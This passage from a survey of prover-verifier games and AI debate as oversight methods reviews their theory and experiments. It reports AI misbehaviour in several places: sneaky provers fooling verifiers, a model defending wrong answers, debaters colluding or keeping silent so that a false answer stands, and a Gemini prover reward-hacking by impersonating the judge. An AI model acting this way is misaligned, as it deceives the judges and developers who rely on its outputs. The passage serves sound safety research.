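Anil and colleagues also studied which equilibrium gradient descent reaches in a game like the one with the 0 and 1. They proved that when the players learn together, it reaches the good equilibrium from any starting point where the prover sends every available message at least occasionally. The verifier soon learns to trust a message that only ever accompanies a "yes", which gives the prover a reason to send it more often. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and keeps its answers short of complete certainty. When the prover leads, gradient descent reaches the uninformative outcome. For the versions where the verifier leads, they showed only that learning reaches the equilibrium if it starts close enough (local convergence).

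In their experiments, they trained the two networks in alternation and looked for an ordinary equilibrium, because calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier often takes too much computation. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also an ordinary one, so they planned to find an ordinary one and then test it. For the test, they froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by optimising the messages directly.

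In the first experiment, the prover had 16 possible messages. The frozen verifier accepted every true claim and no false ones. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim once the prover became adversarial.

The second experiment used small images of red and blue pixels, each containing one plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue but could look at only part of the image, and the prover's message could tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus or, if there wasn't one, of the patch that looked most like one. The frozen verifier again resisted almost every attack. However, this result came from the best point in the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

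The researchers also tried to avoid the coordination problem by first training the prover to classify the images. Its early messages would then carry some information, so the verifier would be less likely to learn to ignore them. They found that updating the verifier several times for each prover update could help for the same reason. These steps improve the starting point and learning speed, but they don't remove the bad equilibrium.

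### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover writes a full solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. One model plays both a *helpful* and a *sneaky* prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince it.

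Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The helpful and sneaky provers train by reinforcement learning against that verifier, which stays fixed.
3. The next round starts again from the original models, and only the collection of solutions carries over.

The sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. In separate attacks on a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, two kinds of sneaky prover succeeded until the fourth round. With a verifier ten times as large, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

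A verifier with one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

Seventy-five people then judged solutions, with at most 45 seconds for each. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check over the rounds. By the end they were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

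Easier checking came with lower accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

#### The reward that fitted the theorem worked less well

Kirchner and colleagues prove their own version of the verifier-first theorem. It requires that a solution matching the prover's role, such as an incorrect solution from the sneaky prover, always earn more than one that doesn't. One of their rewards follows this rule closely, but another breaks it by giving the same penalty to every solution with a below-average verifier score, whether or not it matches the role.

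The second reward trained better. Under the first, the two provers quickly settled into different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. Under the second reward, the provers' styles also diverged in the first round, but by the last round the small model could do little better than guess.

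A verifier can score well in training by recognising the sneaky prover's style. Such a verifier is not sound, because a new prover could fool it by writing incorrect solutions in the helpful prover's style. High accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence that the players have reached the right equilibrium.

### Separating the answer from the proof

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's job. They first train a solver only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then keeps the answer but rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer.

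| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

They prove that in every verifier-first equilibrium of this game, the translator keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is sound and complete. Completeness here covers only the questions the solver gets right. On questions the solver gets wrong, the training reward for convincing the verifier becomes a penalty, so that the translator doesn't learn to defend mistakes.

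The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first to find convincing arguments, which suggests that the verifier had improved. But Kim and Lee report only two rounds in detail and did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. They also note that the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its low score.

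Other recent work has found new ways joint training can fail. *V₁* (2026), which trains a single model both to write solutions and to judge them, warns of an "empty solution loop", in which the model writes blank or obviously wrong solutions because these are easy to judge correctly. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers to check programs for subtle bugs. Their protocols with several rounds of messages improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. But the lone verifier began by rejecting too much code, and training made this worse because it kept only the examples where the verifier had been right. They greatly reduced the problem by replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones, less often as training went on.

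### Interlocking

An older case shows how two cooperating models can get stuck even when they have the same goal. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that explain their predictions by choosing evidence. A selector picks part of a text, such as one sentence of a beer review, and a predictor guesses the rating from that part alone. Both train to make the prediction accurate.

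Suppose one sentence is more informative than the other. Yu and colleagues give this example of the payoff that both models receive:

| | Predictor has learned from the better sentence | Predictor has learned from the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Selector picks the better sentence** | −1 | −10 |
| **Selector picks the worse sentence** | −20 | −2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. A predictor trained only on the worse sentence does badly with the better one, so the selector keeps choosing the worse one and the predictor never learns to use the better one. Yu and colleagues call this *interlocking*.

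To produce it deliberately, they first trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each review and then trained both models together. That sentence is usually about the beer's appearance and contained the right evidence about aroma or palate in at most 0.5% of test reviews. The table shows how often the selector still chose the first sentence.

| Initial training on the first sentence | Aroma, standard method | Aroma, with remedy | Palate, standard method | Palate, with remedy |
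|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 passes | 14.5% | 10.4% | 63.9% | 27.5% |
| 15 passes | 31.2% | 35.7% | 83.1% | 58.0% |
| 20 passes | 80.5% | 41.5% | 100% | 97.0% |

Prediction accuracy barely reflected the problem. With the standard method, accuracy on palate was 77.3% after 10 initial passes and 75.6% after 20, even though by then the selector was choosing the wrong sentence every time.

The remedy adds a second predictor that sees the whole review, with each sentence weighted by the selector's probability of choosing it. This predictor can therefore learn from the better sentence before the selector gives that sentence a high probability. The remedy usually helped, but it failed on palate after the longest initial training.

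Letting the selector move first would not solve the problem for gradient training. Suppose the selector picks the better sentence with probability *s* and the predictor then adapts fully. In the example, the payoff is the larger of 19*s* − 20 and −8*s* − 2. It is −2 at *s* = 0 and −1 at *s* = 1, so a selector that could compare every strategy would choose the better sentence. But the payoff falls to −2.8 at *s* = 0.1 and doesn't rise above −2 until *s* passes about 95%, so a selector that starts near *s* = 0 and learns in small steps would move back toward 0. Yu and colleagues prove that the general training loss has the same shape, and that training can get stuck at points where the selector always makes the same choice.

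### Alternating updates are not commitment

The verifier-first theorems assume a leader that can compare all its strategies and predict the prover's best response to each. Gradient training does neither. For a true leader, the effect of a small change in its strategy *v* on its loss *L* has two parts:

∂*L*/∂*v* + (∂*L*/∂*p*) × (d*p*/d*v*).

The first part is the effect with the prover's strategy *p* held fixed, and the second is the effect of the prover's response. Ordinary alternating training uses only the first.

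Alternating training can get stuck in the coordination problem. In the example with the 0 and 1, a verifier facing a silent prover has nothing to learn while the prover is held fixed. A true leader would take into account that treating silence as a "no" would make the prover reveal the instance. Alternating training can find this improvement only if the prover sometimes reveals the instance anyway.

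A developer can come closer to real commitment by including the second part and letting the prover learn much faster than the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a proof that this converges with high probability, but only to a nearby equilibrium, which may not be the best one. The full calculation is also impractical for large networks. Kirchner and colleagues likewise say they have no guarantee of finding a leader-follower equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. In their method, the verifier commits before each round of prover training, but it learns from earlier provers rather than choosing its strategy by predicting how the next one will respond.

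Committing to a flawed verifier can lead to poor results. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives an example in which an automated search tried to write programs that would score well with different verifiers. Against a sound verifier, the search reached a true quality of 0.869. Against a frozen learned verifier, it found a way to get high scores within about 15 steps, but true quality stayed at 0.178. Correcting the verifier against real outcomes in each round raised this to 0.297, still far below the sound verifier's result.

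For this reason, a test in which the prover only follows an instruction to deceive is weak evidence about soundness. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to hard science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. The rate rose to 9.1% when Sonnet's instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and told it to keep up a convincing defence. Sonnet was not trained against this verifier, so its strategy may have been far from a best response. Freezing the verifier and training a prover to beat it, as Anil and colleagues did, is a harder test. Even if that prover fails, there may still be a false proof that the verifier would accept.

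## Does a zero-sum contest such as debate avoid the problem?

Training a verifier on its accuracy requires questions with known answers, whereas debate is meant for questions that have no trusted answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests training two models against each other. Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a person, or a model trained to predict people's judgements. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

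Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check without having to count the primes.

The debate proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this holds, both debaters will try to be truthful and convincing in every equilibrium.

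### Why the debaters cannot gain together

Debate is a *zero-sum* game, because one debater's gain is always the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and the equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

To prove this, let *u*(*a*, *b*) be Alice's payoff when she plays *a* and Bob plays *b*, so that Bob's payoff is −*u*(*a*, *b*). Suppose (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′) are both equilibria. Bob cannot gain by leaving the second, so *u*(*a*′, *b*′) ≤ *u*(*a*′, *b*). Alice cannot gain by leaving the first, so *u*(*a*′, *b*) ≤ *u*(*a*, *b*). Together,

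*u*(*a*′, *b*′) ≤ *u*(*a*′, *b*) ≤ *u*(*a*, *b*).

Swapping the two equilibria gives the same inequalities in the other direction, so all these payoffs are equal. The pair (*a*′, *b*) is also an equilibrium. Alice cannot get more than *u*(*a*, *b*) against *b*, and Bob cannot hold her below *u*(*a*′, *b*′) when she plays *a*′. Both amounts equal *u*(*a*′, *b*), so neither player can gain by switching.

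The reviewers' game has neither property. Its equilibria give rewards of 0.68 or 1, and a reviewer playing its part of the honest equilibrium does badly against a partner who always says "good". In debate, no equilibrium gives both players more than another does, so they can't both gain by colluding. This remains true when the game is repeated, whereas repetition lets sellers sustain high prices. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but that would let them collude by telling consistent lies.

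A zero-sum game can still have only useless equilibria. Suppose the first reviewer gets a reward of 1 when the verdicts match and the second gets 1 when they differ. Either can guarantee an average reward of 0.5 by tossing a coin, so both average 0.5 in every equilibrium. If the first reviewer reported its impressions honestly more often than it reversed them, the second could win more than half the time by reversing its own. If the first reversed them more often, the second could do the same by being honest. Similar reasoning applies to the second reviewer, so neither reviewer's verdicts reveal anything about the code in any equilibrium of this game, which lacks the judge that makes debate informative.

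### When the judge can be misled

Suppose each debater either tells the truth or lies. If only one is truthful, the judge picks that one with probability *w*. If both tell the truth or both lie, each wins half the time. If a share *x* of opponents is truthful, a truthful debater wins with probability 0.5*x* + *w*(1 − *x*) and a liar with probability (1 − *w*)*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*). The difference is *w* − 0.5, whatever *x* is.

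This game has no break-even share. If *w* is above 0.5, honesty spreads from any starting mix that includes some honest debaters. If *w* is below 0.5, lying spreads instead. With debate, the outcome therefore depends much less on the starting mix and much more on the judge.

The value of *w* can also vary between questions. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge saw only six pixels, which the programs chose. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, whereas the judge was right only 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. But the lies that succeeded were mostly about a few digits. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy, because the programs could reveal only non-zero pixels and so could not show gaps. A debater free to choose its answer could learn to lie about those digits and be honest about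 most others.

Experiments with more realistic judges have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned sides on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% and that of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

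If the judges' mistakes were random, an accuracy of 57.6% would be enough to favour honesty, because the mistakes would average out over many debates. But if the judges are reliably wrong about certain kinds of claim, training will reward lying about those claims.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Three of the five model pairings met this condition.

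### Debaters that do not compete

The theorem applies to the payoffs the debaters act on, which may differ from the rewards the developer assigns. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters so that they are equally strong. But a model might care about how its copy does. If it puts weight *α* on the copy's chance of winning and 1 − *α* on its own chance *p*, it maximises

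(1 − *α*)*p* + *α*(1 − *p*) = *α* + (1 − 2*α*)*p*.

When *α* is 0.5, winning no longer matters to it, and it has no reason to expose a lie.

Goals outside the game can have a similar effect. Suppose both debaters want a particular false answer to stand, and each values this as much as a 30-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning. If exposing the lie would raise a debater's chance from 50% to 70%, the debater would rather stay silent. The game is then no longer zero-sum, even though the rewards still are, because both debaters gain when the false answer stands.

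Training works against such an arrangement because it rewards any debater that happens to expose the lie, so the silence can last only if the debaters rarely try breaking it.

### Training in circles

Even when the only equilibria are good, training may not settle at one. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

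The following invented win rates produce this cycle. A debater that checks for lies does slightly worse against an honest opponent because it uses some of its statements on checking.

| Chance of winning | Against an honest checker | Against an honest non-checker | Against a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest checker** | 50% | 45% | 80% |
| **Honest non-checker** | 55% | 50% | 20% |
| **Liar** | 20% | 80% | 50% |

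The only equilibrium is a mix of about 46% checkers, 46% non-checkers and 8% liars. Under replicator dynamics, the pool circles this mix without getting closer. The reason is that the sum

0.46 ln(checkers) + 0.46 ln(non-checkers) + 0.08 ln(liars)

stays constant, using the exact equilibrium shares as weights, and it is highest at the equilibrium. A pool that starts with 90% checkers and 5% of each other type first loses nearly all its liars. Non-checkers then take over, and liars return and reach 66% of the pool before the checkers recover.

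The shares match the equilibrium when averaged over a full cycle. More generally, when two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. This is an advantage over the reviewers' game, but a developer usually deploys the model from one point in training, and liars could be most common at that point. The developer couldn't detect this from the average win rate, which is 50% throughout.

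Training against a pool of earlier opponents can help, because a debater keeps facing opponents that lie. Irving and colleagues warn that this doesn't always work. Such a pool isn't always necessary either, since the first version of the Go program AlphaGo used one and later versions did not.

### Prover-estimator debate

A debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake, which is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, and splits the possible factors into ranges that she says contain none. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take far too long, so her opponent, Bob, can't say which range contains the error.

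Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job so that he doesn't need to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for those claims.
3. Alice picks a claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
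4. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

In each round, Alice gains if she correctly predicts which way Bob's old and new estimates will disagree. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces his new estimate. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't reliably find a large error in his estimates, so hiding the flaw earns her little.

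The method works only for *stable* arguments. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning it requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 100, because a different step could fail each time.

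Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly in every approximate leader-follower equilibrium where she leads. The result requires that she can answer all the smaller claims on nearly every question and that her arguments are nearly always stable. If they are unstable, Alice loses on average even when she is right, so the scheme becomes less useful but doesn't reward false answers.

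The original 2025 theorem used conditional probabilities to define stability, and this definition contained an error. A July 2026 version corrects it by limiting the probability that each claim, taken on its own, is wrong.

The equilibrium also has to be very precise. The gain from changing strategy must be less than *ε*/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, a *ρ* of 4 and a target of 95% correct answers, the gain must be below 0.00004 on a scale from −1 to 1. A training run could look finished long before the gain is that small.

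Efficiency is another open question. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, and going from two claims to ten multiplies it by about 84 million. The proof that a suitable Bob exists describes a procedure for constructing him, but the procedure needs the true answers, so nobody can run it on the questions debate is meant to answer. The proof does not show whether ordinary training can find him.

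### Has training reached the right equilibrium?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its first main claim is that training has reached an approximate *global* equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any change of policy. At a *local* equilibrium, neither could gain from a small change, but one might gain from a large change.

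| Claim | Evidence offered | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing limits can play an approximate global equilibrium | A proof for the chosen form of debate | It is unclear whether efficient algorithms can construct the debaters |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Further training brings diminishing returns, and the outputs look reasonable | Whether debate training reliably reaches equilibrium is an open question |
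| Training can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | Algorithms can quickly solve leader-follower games small enough to write out in a table | Debate is not such a game, and may need very large argument trees |
| Poor exploration is the main thing that could prevent this | None | The claim is "mostly a hunch", and training could also get stuck at a local minimum |
| The models have explored enough | None yet | Nobody has a reliable way to show this |

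Exploration matters because if a model never tries some highly rewarded strategies, whether by chance or because it avoids them, its reward will level off as if there were nothing better to find. One of several checks Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, its opponent probably hasn't missed a much better strategy.

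The argument needs the step from local to global equilibrium, because the interchangeability proof does not work for local equilibria. The proof compares Alice's strategy in one equilibrium with her strategy in another, which may be very different, while a local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes. Two training runs could therefore show the same diminishing returns but stop at different local equilibria, with different payoffs and levels of honesty.

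Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong argument of this kind. They treat the quality of human judgement as a separate problem, because better exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right answers.

### What debate training has produced

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to argue about short stories that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. Over training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement in accuracy.

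However, the debaters may not have been refuting each other. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read arguments for both sides from models that had not seen each other's claims. The researchers also assigned each debater a side, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would choose to be honest. They compared versions of the model with each other but did not test whether training had converged, and they expected further training to help.

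In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or collapsed into uninformative equilibria. This is a warning about small models, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two rewards did not sum to zero. They trained the estimator directly on another model's verdicts and rewarded the prover partly for correct final answers.

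The strongest evidence for debate training comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained one Gemini model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker Gemini model, kept fixed during training, judged whether Alice was right. Alice's reward was the share of eight judgements in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share, apart from penalties for bad formatting and excessive length.

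When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert text impersonating the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in nearly every solution. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob as an opponent, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. With Bob, it also stayed near its peak, which matters more for tasks where the developer can't measure accuracy and so doesn't know when to stop training.

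The reward largely overrode instructions about honesty. Bob was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, but he learned almost never to concede. When Alice was prompted to give wrong answers, she still reached a similar peak accuracy through training. This suggests that competition can overcome some unwanted behaviour, though Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild because the behaviour came from a prompt, not earlier training.

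Debate worked only with a limit on the length of Bob's criticism. In early experiments without one, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Alice has little incentive to answer correctly if Bob wins either way. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop Bob from explaining subtle errors.

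Kenton and colleagues checked for convergence by matching versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training, because the win rate can stay steady while both players are still changing. Alice improved against fixed versions of Bob for about the first 40% of training, and Bob improved against fixed versions of Alice for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling.

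This is evidence that training had settled, but not that it had reached a global equilibrium. The matches paired players only 5% of training apart, so they could miss a slow cycle. Each player also faced only opponents from the same run, and a different strategy might have beaten them all. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions when trained on the correct answers, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge that they were wrong. The plateau may therefore be due as much to how hard this judge was to persuade as to the limits of what Bob could find.
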